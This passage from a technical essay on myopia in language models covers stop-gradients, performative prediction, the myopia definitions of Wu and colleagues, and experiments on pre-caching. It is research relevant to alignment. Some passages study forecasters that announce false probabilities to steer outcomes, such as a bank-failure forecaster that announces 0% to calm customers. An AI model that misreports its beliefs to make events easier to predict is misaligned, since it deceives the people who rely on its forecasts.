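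Another of Oesterheld's cases concerns consequence-blindness. Suppose $z_2$ is always 0 when $z_1$ is 0, but depends on $x$ in a complicated way when $z_1$ is 1. A predictor that could steer events would prefer $z_1=0$, because $z_2$ would then be easy to predict. Now suppose $z_1$ is 0 half the time and $x$ gives no information about when. If $g_1$ assigns each value a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69. If it assigns 0 a probability of 0.9, its average loss rises to 1.20. The loss on $z_2$ stays the same, because $g_2$ still receives the true $z_1$.

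None of this makes $g_1$ cognitively myopic. If working out $z_2$ helps to predict $z_1$, then the loss on $z_1$ will train $g_1$ to work out $z_2$. The incentives for the two parts of the model that come before $z_2$ are:

| Part | Thinking about $z_2$ | Helping to predict $z_2$ | Influencing $z_2$ through the answer for $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder $f$ | Favoured when it improves either prediction | Favoured | Not favoured while $g_2$ reads the true $z_1$ |
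| Predictor $g_1$ | Favoured when it improves the prediction of $z_1$ | Not favoured | Not favoured |

The encoder's consequence-blindness depends on teacher forcing. If $g_2$ read the answer from $g_1$ during training, the gradient from $\ell_2$ could flow through that answer into $f$. Oesterheld notes that training would then push $f$ to trick $g_1$ into calculations that help with $z_2$, unless a stop-gradient blocked the path. Even then, $g_1$ would stay myopic, because its own update would still exclude the gradient from $\ell_2$.

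### Next-token myopia

In *Steering Behaviour*, Murphy and Kinniment (2022) defined myopia specifically for language models. When a myopic model generates the next token, it uses what it has learned only to minimize the loss on that token. A non-myopic model can incur a higher loss on the next token if this lowers the total over several tokens. They saw no obvious incentive for non-myopia in next-token training, but expected it to come from later training that scores whole completions.

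The writer gwern objected in the comments that language models clearly do look ahead. To choose between "a" and "an", a model needs some idea of the word that comes after. When gwern described a fierce orange predator from India to GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, it preferred "a", which fits "tiger". For a clever orange ape from Indonesia it was split about 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and completed "orangutan" after either one. (gwern suspected that the split reflected people's own uncertainty over "a orangutan".)

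Murphy and Kinniment accepted that GPT-3 was probably inferring later words, but denied that this ruled out myopia. The model infers "orangutan" to predict "an", without giving up any accuracy on "an" to predict "orangutan" better. The example is therefore evidence against cognitive myopia but not against next-token myopia.

A definition that refers to the purpose of a model's learning is harder to test. Murphy and Kinniment asked models to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B, one friendly and the other offensive. Across 1,088 prompts, three of the four fine-tuned models shifted probability away from the offensive answer's label. They first interpreted this as non-myopia, because the label is harmless and only the words after it are offensive. They later recognized that a model might have learned to avoid a label that appears beside offensive text, without anticipating anything.

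Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that the distinction was clear. An ordinary next-token predictor would also not count as myopic if its prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive. Christiano thought such behaviour should be classified the same way whether it came from a prompt or from training on whole conversations. The post's authors replied that they would draw different conclusions from the same behaviour depending on how the model had been trained. So one often cannot tell from a model's outputs alone whether it has next-token myopia.

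One test they suggested does separate the alternatives in principle. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text. It is followed 9,999 times by an ordinary English word and once by the token "~!@" and then a long run of the letter "a". A myopic model gives "~!@" a probability of 1 in 10,000. A model that optimized for easy later predictions would produce it much more often, because a run of identical letters is very easy to predict.

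The summed loss does not reward this. If the model raised the probability of "~!@" to one half and scaled down the others, its loss would rise by about 0.69 at each of the 9,999 ordinary occurrences, and the training text would not contain any more "a"s.

### The proper-loss objection

Another comment under the same post objects to the definition itself, arguing that with a proper loss, a predictor that optimizes only for the next token will arrive at the same probabilities as one that optimizes for the next several. A loss is proper if predicting the true probabilities minimizes its average value. The logarithmic loss is proper, so if a token follows some text 30% of the time, predicting 30% minimizes the average loss.

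Suppose that after some text the next token is "is" 60% of the time and "was" 40% of the time. A greedy predictor, scored only on that token, gets its best score by predicting those probabilities. A look-ahead predictor, scored on the next two tokens as a pair, gets its best score by giving every pair its true probability, so the probabilities of the pairs that begin with "is" add up to 60%. The look-ahead predictor therefore gives the first token the same probabilities as the greedy predictor, and distorting them would not improve its score.

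For the logarithmic loss the connection is even closer, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The right-hand side is the summed per-token loss without the first token's term. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call a related argument the chain-rule-of-probability defence. The argument is that an expressive enough next-token predictor can produce any distribution over sequences, including one that reflects careful planning.

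The objection applies to assigning probabilities but not to choosing tokens. Suppose the next token is "A" with probability 0.6, followed by any of ten equally likely tokens, or "B" with probability 0.4, always followed by the same token. Picking the most likely token at each step gives a sequence that starts with "A" and has probability 0.06. The most likely sequence starts with "B" and has probability 0.4. In the setting that *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies, a model's next-token probabilities are quick to compute, but finding its most likely complete sequence can be hard.

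Beam search looks for likelier sequences by keeping several partial continuations and comparing them. A commenter on *Steering Behaviour* wrote that this would trivially remove most myopia within a sentence, but found it hard to believe that it would make a meaningful difference to alignment. Beam search changes how people use the model's probabilities without changing the model.

### Limited capacity

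The objection assumes that the model can reach the true probabilities. If it can't, it has to be wrong somewhere, and the greedy and look-ahead objectives may prefer different errors. Oesterheld's encoder makes this easy to see. Let $x$ consist of two independent fair coin flips. The first item, $z_1$, matches the first flip 80% of the time, and $z_2$ always matches the second flip. If the encoder can pass on only one of the flips, the average losses are:

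| What the encoder passes on | Loss on $z_1$ | Loss on $z_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flip | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Second flip | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both flips, if it has room | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

An objective that counts only $z_1$ makes the encoder transmit the first flip. The summed objective makes it transmit the second, which worsens the score on $z_1$ by 0.19. If the encoder has room for both flips, the conflict between the objectives disappears, which is consistent with the objection. Wu and colleagues found signs of such a trade-off in a small GPT-2 model, where training without the cross-position gradient improved predictions near the start of a text and worsened them later.

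Even when the encoder passes on the second flip, $g_1$ gives the most accurate probabilities that its information allows, which are 50–50 because it has no information about $z_1$. The model as a whole therefore accepts a higher loss on the next token to reduce the total loss, which is how Murphy and Kinniment describe non-myopia, but it never distorts a prediction to steer what follows. Their definition doesn't distinguish between these two behaviors. The proper-loss objection refutes the idea that next-token training rewards steering, but not the idea that a limited model sacrifices some accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones.

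How often a model falls short of the true probabilities depends on the text as well as on the model's size. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a text beginning "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Such a text is easy to write by choosing two primes first and multiplying them. A model predicting from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it, which researchers generally believe to be infeasible for large enough numbers. With unlimited computation, next-token training and whole-document training would have the same solution, but no model of practical size can compute that solution for texts like these.

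Ordinary writing may have a milder version of this problem, since people often settle on a conclusion before they write the sentences leading up to it. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) argues that predicting each token from the past is not always the simplest way to describe a text that records an agent's behaviour. Its proposed model samples possible continuations and attends to them while predicting the next token.

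Limited capacity can also make the model with the lowest summed loss differ from the best model of whole sequences. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare models by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They construct cases in which the best available model is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the truth, but next-token training selects one whose distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens, until it reaches a ceiling. If the available models include the true distribution, length has no such effect. The failure occurs because the logarithmic loss ranks imperfect models differently from Hellinger distance. Training doesn't neglect later tokens, since the summed loss includes every token.

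Cao and Vempala also prove a result in the other direction for recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Suppose training finds the lowest next-token loss for a given size of network, and a slightly larger network would hardly improve on it. Then no test below a certain size that examines the next $k$ tokens can reliably distinguish the network's text from real text. If such a test existed, one could build it into a somewhat larger network and use it to correct the predictions. A test with an advantage of $\alpha$ would cut the average loss per token by at least $\alpha^2/4k$, which contradicts the assumption that a larger network would hardly improve the loss.

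The required network size grows only polynomially with $k$ and does not depend on the document's length. So long-range structure does not require perfect predictions. However, the proof's bound on running time grows exponentially with $k$, which makes the guarantee less practical. The proof also assumes the full summed loss, so the guarantee does not cover a network trained without the cross-position gradient.

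A model may also miss the true probabilities because training fails to find them. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave models a map with several paths leading out from a central point, and asked for the path to a given goal. A model can find the right first step by tracing the path back from the goal. After that step, teacher forcing makes the task trivial, because the model is given the true previous point and only has to look up the next one on the map. Models learned this shortcut for the later steps but never learned to choose the first step, even on new maps of the same kind. Gradients from the later losses could have trained a transformer to work out the route in advance, but once the shortcut had brought those losses close to zero, they supplied almost no gradient to the earlier computation.

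## Definitions based on what the optimiser is allowed to adjust

Demski's weights $f_n(i)$ determine which losses count towards a decision. One could instead count every loss and restrict how training may lower it. In a language model, training would then improve what each position does with the hidden states it reads, while treating those hidden states as fixed. A model is myopic under this definition if training restricted in this way could not improve it further.

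### Two channels of influence

The idea goes back to *Partial Agency*, where Demski considers quantities that depend on an agent in two ways. The agent improves the quantity through one channel and treats the other as fixed, although its choices affect both. Demski's example is the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player would gain by changing strategy while everyone else kept theirs. Write $F(a',a)$ for a player's payoff from following strategy $a$ when the other players respond to strategy $a'$. If the others know what the player does, $a'$ and $a$ are really the same strategy. The player nevertheless picks $a$ as if $a'$ could not move:

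$$a^*\in\arg\max_a F(a^*,a)$$

A player who used both channels would maximize $F(a,a)$ instead.

The two can give opposite answers. Suppose the other player always copies the agent's strategy. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With the other player's move held fixed, defecting always scores higher (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so the only solution of the equation is for both to defect and get 1. An agent that took the copying into account would cooperate and get 3.

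Training by gradient descent can ignore a channel in the same way. Let $x$ be the agent's parameters and $y(x)$ whatever responds to them. The reward $R(x,y(x))$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dx}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dx}$$

and a stop-gradient on $y$ deletes the last term. Each update then takes a step $\delta$ that would improve the reward if $y$ stayed where it was. But $y$ does respond, so the agent aims for $R(x+\delta,\,y(x))$ and ends up with $R(x+\delta,\,y(x+\delta))$, which may be worse than where it started.

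In a language model, teacher forcing holds the text after an output fixed, but the optimiser can still adjust the hidden states at earlier positions through the cross-position gradient. So training can have a stop-gradient through the text without having one through the hidden states.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In the comments on his post, Demski accepted that optimizing in only one direction is not equivalent to being myopic, and that myopia may be the weaker condition. In the earlier bank example, an absolutely myopic forecaster could bring about the failure it predicted, whereas a stop-gradient prevents the forecaster from choosing a forecast because it would have that effect.

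Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, worked out what such a forecaster would say. Let $p$ be the probability it announces and $f(p)$ the probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. Write $\ell(p,q)$ for the average loss from announcing $p$ when the true probability is $q$. A forecaster that uses both channels minimizes $\ell(p,f(p))$. One with a stop-gradient in front of $f$ settles only where

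$$p^*=\arg\min_p \ell(p,f(p^*))$$

A loss is strictly proper if only the true probability gives the lowest average loss. With such a loss, the right-hand side equals $f(p^*)$, so the condition becomes $p^*=f(p^*)$. This means the forecast is correct after people have reacted to it.

Suppose a bank's chance of failing is $f(p)=0.1+0.5p$, and the loss is the squared error. The only fixed point is 20%, since $0.1+0.5\times0.2=0.2$, and its average loss is 0.16. A forecaster free to use both channels would announce 0%, because the bank would then fail 10% of the time and the average loss would be 0.10. The announcement is false, but it calms customers and makes the outcome easier to predict. With the stop-gradient, a forecaster that starts at 0% and repeatedly revises its announcement to match the resulting failure rate announces 10%, then 15%, then 17.5%, and approaches 20%.

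*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the paper that grew out of this work, proves that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson therefore prefer forecasters with a stop-gradient, though they point out that searching for a fixed point can also have bad consequences. If there are several fixed points, the starting point and the details of the search determine which one the forecaster reaches.

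Both conditions have names in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which covers any model whose use changes the data it meets. A bank's credit model, for example, may assign a risky borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ be the distribution of data that results from using weights $\theta'$, and let

$$F(\theta',\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta')}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

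be the average loss of weights $\theta$ on that data. Weights are performatively optimal if they minimize $F(\theta,\theta)$, and performatively stable if $\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta F(\theta^*,\theta)$. In general neither property implies the other, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Stability is also much easier to check. One retrains the model on the data that its own use produced and sees whether retraining can improve it. To confirm that a model is optimal, one would have to compare it with every other possible model, each on the data that it would produce.

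### Myopia with separate weights

Wu and colleagues give the definitions of myopia that apply most directly to a transformer. They begin with the case in which every position has its own copy of the weights. Their Definition 1 calls the copies $\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_n$ untied-myopic if

$$\tilde\theta_i\in\arg\min_{\theta_i}\ell_i(\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_{i-1},\theta_i)\qquad\text{for every } i$$

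Each copy minimises the loss on its own prediction, given what the earlier positions have computed, and later losses do not affect it.

Definition 2 measures what this costs. Write $w$ for a full list of copies, one per position, and $\mathbb{M}$ for the set of lists that are untied-myopic. The untied myopia gap is

$$\min_{w\in\mathbb{M}}\ell(w)-\min_{w}\ell(w)\;\ge\;0$$

where $\ell$ is the total loss. If several choices are myopic, the gap uses the one with the lowest total.

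In the two-position example, position 1 predicts $t_1$ with a target of 1, and position 2 predicts $t_1+t_2$ with a target of 4. The untied-myopic copies are $t_1=1$ and $t_2=3$. Both predictions are then exact, so the total loss and the gap are both 0. Position 2 can reach its target by adjusting $t_2$ alone, so help from position 1 would not reduce the loss further.

### Myopia with shared weights

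A real transformer uses the same weights at every position, but simply adding that requirement to Definition 1 does not work. Requiring a single $\theta$ to minimize $\ell_i(\theta,\dots,\theta)$ at each position fails because, as Wu and colleagues point out, this minimization also adjusts the earlier copies for the benefit of position $i$, which a myopic model should not do. In the example, the loss at position 2 is minimized at $t=2$, provided the copy at position 1 also rises to 2. The loss at position 1 is still minimized at $t=1$, so no single weight minimizes both. Holding the earlier copies fixed and then requiring all copies to be equal also fails, because the only untied-myopic solution has copies of 1 and 3.

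Definition 3 avoids both problems by adding up the losses before minimizing. Weights $\tilde\theta$ are tied-myopic if

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The earlier positions keep the weights $\tilde\theta$, and the optimiser may change only the copy of the weights that makes the current prediction. That copy has to do well on average over all positions. Let $F(\theta',\theta)$ be the total loss over all positions when each prediction is made with weights $\theta$ and the positions before it use $\theta'$. The condition is then the same as before, $\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_\theta F(\tilde\theta,\theta)$.

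The match with performative stability is exact. At each position, the model's input is the current token and the hidden states from earlier positions. Those hidden states are data whose distribution depends on the weights $\theta'$ that produced them. A model is therefore tied-myopic if it does as well as possible on the hidden states it generates, without having adjusted them to be useful. Ordinary training minimizes $F(\theta,\theta)$, whose minimizer is the performative optimum.

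For the example, the sum is

$$F(t',t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2+\tfrac12(t'+t-4)^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $t$ alone is $(t-1)+(t'+t-4)$. Setting $t'=t$ then gives $3t-5=0$, so the myopic fixed point is $5/3$. Setting $t'=t$ before differentiating gives $5t-9=0$, so the ordinary optimum is a weight of $9/5$.

| Weights | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies, myopic (1 and 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
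| Shared, lowest total (9/5) | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.400 |
| Shared, myopic (5/3) | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Shared, best for position 1 alone (1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The tied myopia gap, which compares the best tied-myopic model with the best model that has shared weights, is about 0.044. Removing the cross-position gradient moves the weight from 1.8 to $5/3$ (about 1.67). This is closer to 1, the value that minimises position 1's own loss, but most of the distance remains. At $5/3$, position 1's own loss pushes the weight down exactly as strongly as position 2's loss pushes it up. This is circuit sharing, which Definition 3 permits, so a model can be tied-myopic even if sharing weights between positions makes its predictions worse at one of them.

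Isolating the early positions requires both a stop-gradient and separate weights. Rofin and colleagues trained some models with both, using one set of weights before a chosen position and another after it, so that nothing beyond that position could influence the earlier weights. They compare the result to a patient whose brain hemispheres cannot communicate, although later positions in the model can still use the hidden states of earlier ones.

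Definition 4 applies to one particular model, whereas the gap compares the best models of two kinds. For weights $\theta^*$, the local myopia bonus is

$$\hat c(\theta^*)=\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\Big)\;\ge\;0$$

The bonus is the most that a model could reduce the loss on its current predictions if its past hidden states stayed fixed and its present computation no longer had to prepare for later positions. A tied-myopic model has a bonus of 0. In the example, the ordinary optimum is a weight of 1.8. If the past copy stays at 1.8, the best value for the present copy is 1.6. Each position's loss is then 0.18, and the total falls from 0.40 to 0.36, so the bonus is 0.04. No single weight can reach a total of 0.36, because that requires different weights for the past and the present.

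### When myopic training reaches the fixed point

The definitions so far describe a finished model. Wu and colleagues also ask whether gradient descent without the cross-position terms leads to such a model. If each position has its own copy of the weights, updates to position 1's copy never depend on later positions, so that copy converges first. The hidden states that position 2 receives have then almost stopped changing, so its copy converges next, and so on along the sequence. The proof requires each loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Each loss must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient never changes faster than some fixed rate.

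Shared weights complicate matters, since improving the present copy also changes the past. Theorem 13 says that if $F$ is strongly convex, smooth and forward-biased, there is a step size at which the updates

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta F(\theta',\theta)\Big|_{\theta'=\theta}$$

converge to a tied-myopic solution. Forward bias concerns two matrices of second derivatives. $H_{\theta\theta}$ tells how the gradient changes when the present copy moves, and $H_{\theta'\theta}$ how it changes when the past copies move. With shared weights they all move together, so the relevant quantity is

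$$H_{\theta\theta}+H_{\theta'\theta}$$

wherever $\theta'=\theta$. Forward bias requires this sum to be positive definite, and the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue to stay below some bound. Roughly, the model must depend more on its present weights than on its past ones. Wu and colleagues find this plausible because the past can influence a prediction only through attention, while the present also has its feedforward blocks.

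In the two-position example, the second derivatives are 2 and 1, which sum to 3. With a step size of 0.1, each update closes 30% of the remaining distance to $5/3$, so a weight that starts at 1 goes to 1.2, then 1.34, then about 1.44.

If position 2 instead predicts $t_2-2t_1$, still with a target of 4, the losses remain strongly convex and smooth, but the second derivatives become 2 and −2, which sum to 0. At a starting weight of 1, position 2 predicts −1, far below its target. Raising $t_2$ alone would increase the prediction, so myopic training raises the shared weight. But this also raises $t_1$, which lowers the prediction by twice as much as $t_2$ raises it. The weight increases by 0.5 at every step without limit, and the total loss grows with it. No tied-myopic solution exists, so the tied myopia gap is undefined. Ordinary training still converges, to a weight of −1.5.

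Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for models that change their own data. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and developers keep retraining a model on the data that its last version produced, the model converges to a single stable point when $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds how far the data shift per unit change in the weights, $\gamma$ measures the loss's curvature and $\beta$ its smoothness. If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their counterexamples, with a linear loss, the weight alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data depend on it.

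They also show that stable and optimal weights are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Applied to transformers, this suggests that myopic and ordinary training should produce similar weights when changing the weights hardly changes the hidden states that later positions use.

A transformer's loss is not strongly convex, however. Swapping two units in a feedforward block, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. A strongly convex loss has only one best set of weights, so it cannot have this symmetry unless the two units are identical. Theorem 13 makes it reasonable to think of removing the cross-position gradient as training for Definition 3, but it does not guarantee that a myopically trained language model satisfies the definition.

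### The cost of a limited hidden state

In the two-position example, the positions conflict because they share a weight. Positions can also conflict because a hidden state has too little capacity to serve both, and this second kind of conflict is the one that matters for the claim that language models sacrifice next-token accuracy.

Let position 1 see two independent random numbers, $u$ and $v$, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its hidden state has room for only one number,

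$$h=\alpha u+\beta v,\qquad \alpha^2+\beta^2=1$$

From $h$, position 1 must predict $u$. Position 2 sees only $h$ and must predict $2v$. If each position makes the best linear prediction it can, the average squared errors are $1-\alpha^2$ at position 1 and $4(1-\beta^2)=4\alpha^2$ at position 2:

| What position 1 passes on | Error on $u$ | Error on $2v$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ only (myopic) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
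| An equal mix | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $v$ only (lowest total) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The myopic solution passes $u$ forward, because position 1 then predicts perfectly. Passing $v$ forward instead gives the lowest total loss, although position 1 can then do no better than predict 0. The myopia gap is $4-1=3$. Sharing the weights would make no difference here, because the two positions use different weights. Position 1 uses the weights that form $h$ and predict $u$, and position 2 uses only the weight that predicts $2v$.

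Wu and colleagues split the gap into a myopia bonus, which is what the current prediction gains from ignoring the future, and a myopia malus, which is what later predictions lose. They subtract the best model's loss from the myopic model's, so the bonus is zero or negative and the malus is zero or positive. Here the bonus is $0-1=-1$ and the malus is $4-0=4$. (The local myopia bonus of Definition 4 has the opposite sign. At the solution with the lowest total it is +1, because position 1 could remove its entire error by switching to $u$.)

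Splitting the gap into a bonus and a malus matters because the gap can be small even when the model gives up a lot of accuracy at one position to improve another. If position 2 had to predict $1.1v$ instead of $2v$, the myopic total would be 1.21 and the lowest total would be 1, for a gap of only 0.21. The best model would still give up all of position 1's accuracy, so the bonus would be −1, as before, and the malus 1.21. A language model with a small myopia gap might therefore predict the current token much less accurately in order to prepare for later ones, while reducing its total loss only slightly. Measuring the bonus at every position would show whether this happens, but each measurement requires solving a separate optimization problem, which for a transformer means a full training run, so Wu and colleagues estimate the local bonus instead.

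### What remains with unlimited capacity

A reader of *How LLMs are and are not myopic* asked whether a model would sacrifice next-token accuracy even with infinite capacity, and asked for a simple example if so. Two others replied that the claim was about limited capacity. The example supports their reply, but it also shows that the cross-position gradient would still matter.

If position 1 has room for two numbers, it can store both $u$ and $kv$, where $k$ is a trainable weight. Position 2 multiplies the stored $kv$ by its own weight $r$, so its average squared error is $(2-rk)^2$. With $k=1$ and $r=2$, both positions predict perfectly, so there is no sacrifice and the bonus is 0.

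This solution also satisfies Definition 1. Position 1's loss is 0 for every $k$, so every $k$ minimizes it, including the one that is best for position 2. Definition 2 uses the myopic solution with the lowest total loss, so the gap is 0.

Myopic training does not push $k$ towards that solution, because the gradient of position 1's loss with respect to $k$ is always 0. If $k$ starts at 0, it stays there, position 2 receives no information about $v$, and the total loss remains 4. Ordinary training adds the gradient from position 2's loss, which is $-2r(2-rk)$. At $k=0$ and $r=1$ this is −4, so $k$ increases from the first step.

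If $k$ happened to start at 0.1, position 2 could learn to multiply by 20 and recover $v$ without help from training at position 1. But this works only because $v$ is already in the input. A result that takes several steps to compute, such as the city looked up at "Tower", is much less likely to appear in a hidden state by luck.

The same thing happens in any task if the model has enough capacity to give the true probabilities at every position. No change to its weights can lower the loss at any position, whether or not the past stays fixed. The model therefore satisfies Definitions 1 and 3 automatically, even if it computes many features only because later losses trained it to. Its local myopia bonus is also zero. With unlimited capacity, the myopia gap is zero for every task, so it cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues take a small gap to mean that a model can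 do nearly as well without pre-caching. That inference fails when preparing for later positions doesn't worsen the current prediction, because the myopic solution that closes the gap may also do a lot of such preparation.

Even a tiny penalty on storage would change the result. If we add $0.001k^2$ to position 1's loss, that loss is minimised at $k=0$. Position 2 then has an error of 4, while the lowest possible total stays close to 0, so the gap rises from 0 to about 4. Weight decay, which developers often use, would have a similar effect on $k$, because it steadily shrinks weights when no loss gradient counteracts it. The convergence theorems assume strong convexity, which excludes ties of this kind, so they do not cover the case in which the definition and the training method give different results.

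Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token does without it. This definition makes the tie explicit, because another optimal predictor may still compute the feature, as position 1 may store $v$. They argue that if a feature is useless at every position, a model trained without the cross-position gradient can learn it only by accident. In their task of marking the tokens that follow "A", a model with spare capacity could mark them without worsening its current predictions, so a good solution could count as myopic even though myopic training did not find one.

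Developers who use a stop-gradient can still restore the missing signal by other means. If they train many myopic models from different starting values of $k$, limit how large $r$ can grow, and keep the model with the lowest total loss, they will tend to keep one that happened to store $v$. Treutlein and Hudson describe the same loophole for forecasters. If developers choose between learning algorithms by their accumulated loss over an episode, they will favour algorithms that use both channels, whatever stop-gradients each update contains. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) explains that this matters when a forecaster's announcements affect events, because the algorithm with the best score would usually misreport its beliefs.

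## Ways of cutting the gradient and what they cost

To find out how much a language model gains from the cross-position gradient, researchers train one model normally and another with myopic training, then compare their losses. Wu et al. and Rofin et al. both did this with ordinary text. Myopic training raised the loss by 0.12 per token in one experiment and by 0.76 in the other. The two groups put the stop-gradient in different places, which may explain part of the difference.

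### Two places for the stop-gradient

When position 5 attends to "Tower", it uses a key and a value that the model makes by multiplying the hidden state there, $h_i$, by two weight matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Wu and colleagues apply the stop-gradient (written sg) to the hidden state before the multiplication:

$$\tilde k_i=\text{sg}(h_i)\,W_K,\qquad \tilde v_i=\text{sg}(h_i)\,W_V$$

The loss on "Paris" can no longer change how the model computes $h_i$, but it still trains the matrices to extract the information in $h_i$ that is useful at position 5. This fits the group's choice to count the matrices as part of the attending position's computation.

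Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the multiplication:

$$\tilde k_i=\text{sg}(h_i W_K),\qquad \tilde v_i=\text{sg}(h_i W_V)$$

Both groups exempt a position's own key and value from the cut, because the loss at a position has to train the computation at that position. So if the code follows this description, $W_K$ and $W_V$ learn only from each position's attention to itself, although the model also uses them to read every earlier position. The query matrix still learns from attention to earlier positions, because the query comes from the position doing the reading.

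A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose position 5 puts 90% of its attention on "Tower" and 10% on itself, and the hidden states at those two places are the single numbers 1 and −1. With a value weight $w$, the attention head outputs $0.9w-0.1w=0.8w$. Suppose also that raising this output would lower the loss on "Paris" at a rate of 1. If we treat the attention weights as fixed, the gradients are:

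| Training | Gradient on $w$ | Gradient on the hidden state at "Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.8 | −0.9$w$ |
| Stop-gradient before the multiplication | −0.8 | 0 |
| Stop-gradient after the multiplication | +0.1 | 0 |

Placing the stop-gradient before the multiplication by $w$ gives $w$ the same gradient as in ordinary training. If it comes after the multiplication, $w$ gets a gradient only from the position's attention to itself, which in this example pushes $w$ in the wrong direction. In a real model, training sums the matrix's gradient over many positions and texts, so the matrix may still learn something useful. But it learns to extract information from earlier positions only to the extent that this resembles extracting information from the current one.

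### Variants that change the past or the weights

Wu and colleagues built their method from a more general attention mechanism. Each position uses its own key and value as usual, together with substitutes $\tilde k_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for every earlier position:

$$o_j=\frac{e^{q_j\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}\,v_j+\sum_{i<j}e^{q_j\cdot \tilde k_i/\sqrt{d_h}}\,\tilde v_i}{e^{q_j\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}+\sum_{i<j}e^{q_j\cdot \tilde k_i/\sqrt{d_h}}}$$

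In myopic training the substitutes are numerically equal to the real keys and values, and only the updates differ.

The substitutes can also come from another model. Wu and colleagues describe a local myopic model, which learns to predict as well as it can from the past keys and values of a frozen, ordinarily trained transformer. Training doesn't push the new model to prepare information for later positions, because no later position reads its hidden states. The improvement in its predictions over the frozen model's is an estimate of the frozen model's local myopia bonus.

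As a baseline, Wu and colleagues set all past keys and values to zero. A zero key still receives some attention, but its value contributes nothing, so the model can use only the current token and its position to make a prediction. They call this a transformer bigram model, after the old method of predicting each word from the one before it.

Rofin and colleagues also trained untied models, which use separate weights before and after a chosen position and no stop-gradient. Gradients from later losses can then reach the earlier weights only through attention, so the two parts cannot share circuits, but pre-caching is still possible.

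| Variant | Source of past keys and values | Later losses adjust earlier hidden states through attention | Key and value weights learn from reading the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Same model | Yes | Yes |
| Myopic, Wu and colleagues | Same model, stop-gradient before the multiplication | No | Yes |
| Myopic, Rofin and colleagues | Same model, stop-gradient after the multiplication | No | No |
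| Local myopic | Frozen ordinary model | No | No |
| Untied | Same model, with two sets of weights | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer bigram | Zeros | No | No |

Neither kind of myopic training removes circuit sharing, because the positions still share their weights.

### Tasks that need preparation

To check that myopic training blocks pre-caching, Wu and colleagues designed a task that is very hard without it. At each of 64 positions the model sees a random number $x_n$ and a flag $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It must output

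$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the flag is 0, the model repeats the current number. When it is 1, the model needs the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at every position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. Without the sines from the first layer, the second layer has to compute all ten at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

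The ordinary models learned to prepare. After the first layer, a linear readout could recover $\sin(10x_n)$ from the hidden state at position $n$, where it is no use for the current answer. The readout could not have obtained the sine from the input directly, because the correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ is practically zero. The myopic models did far worse. These are their errors divided by $p$, on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1.26:

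| Chance that the model needs the sum ($p$) | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.007 |

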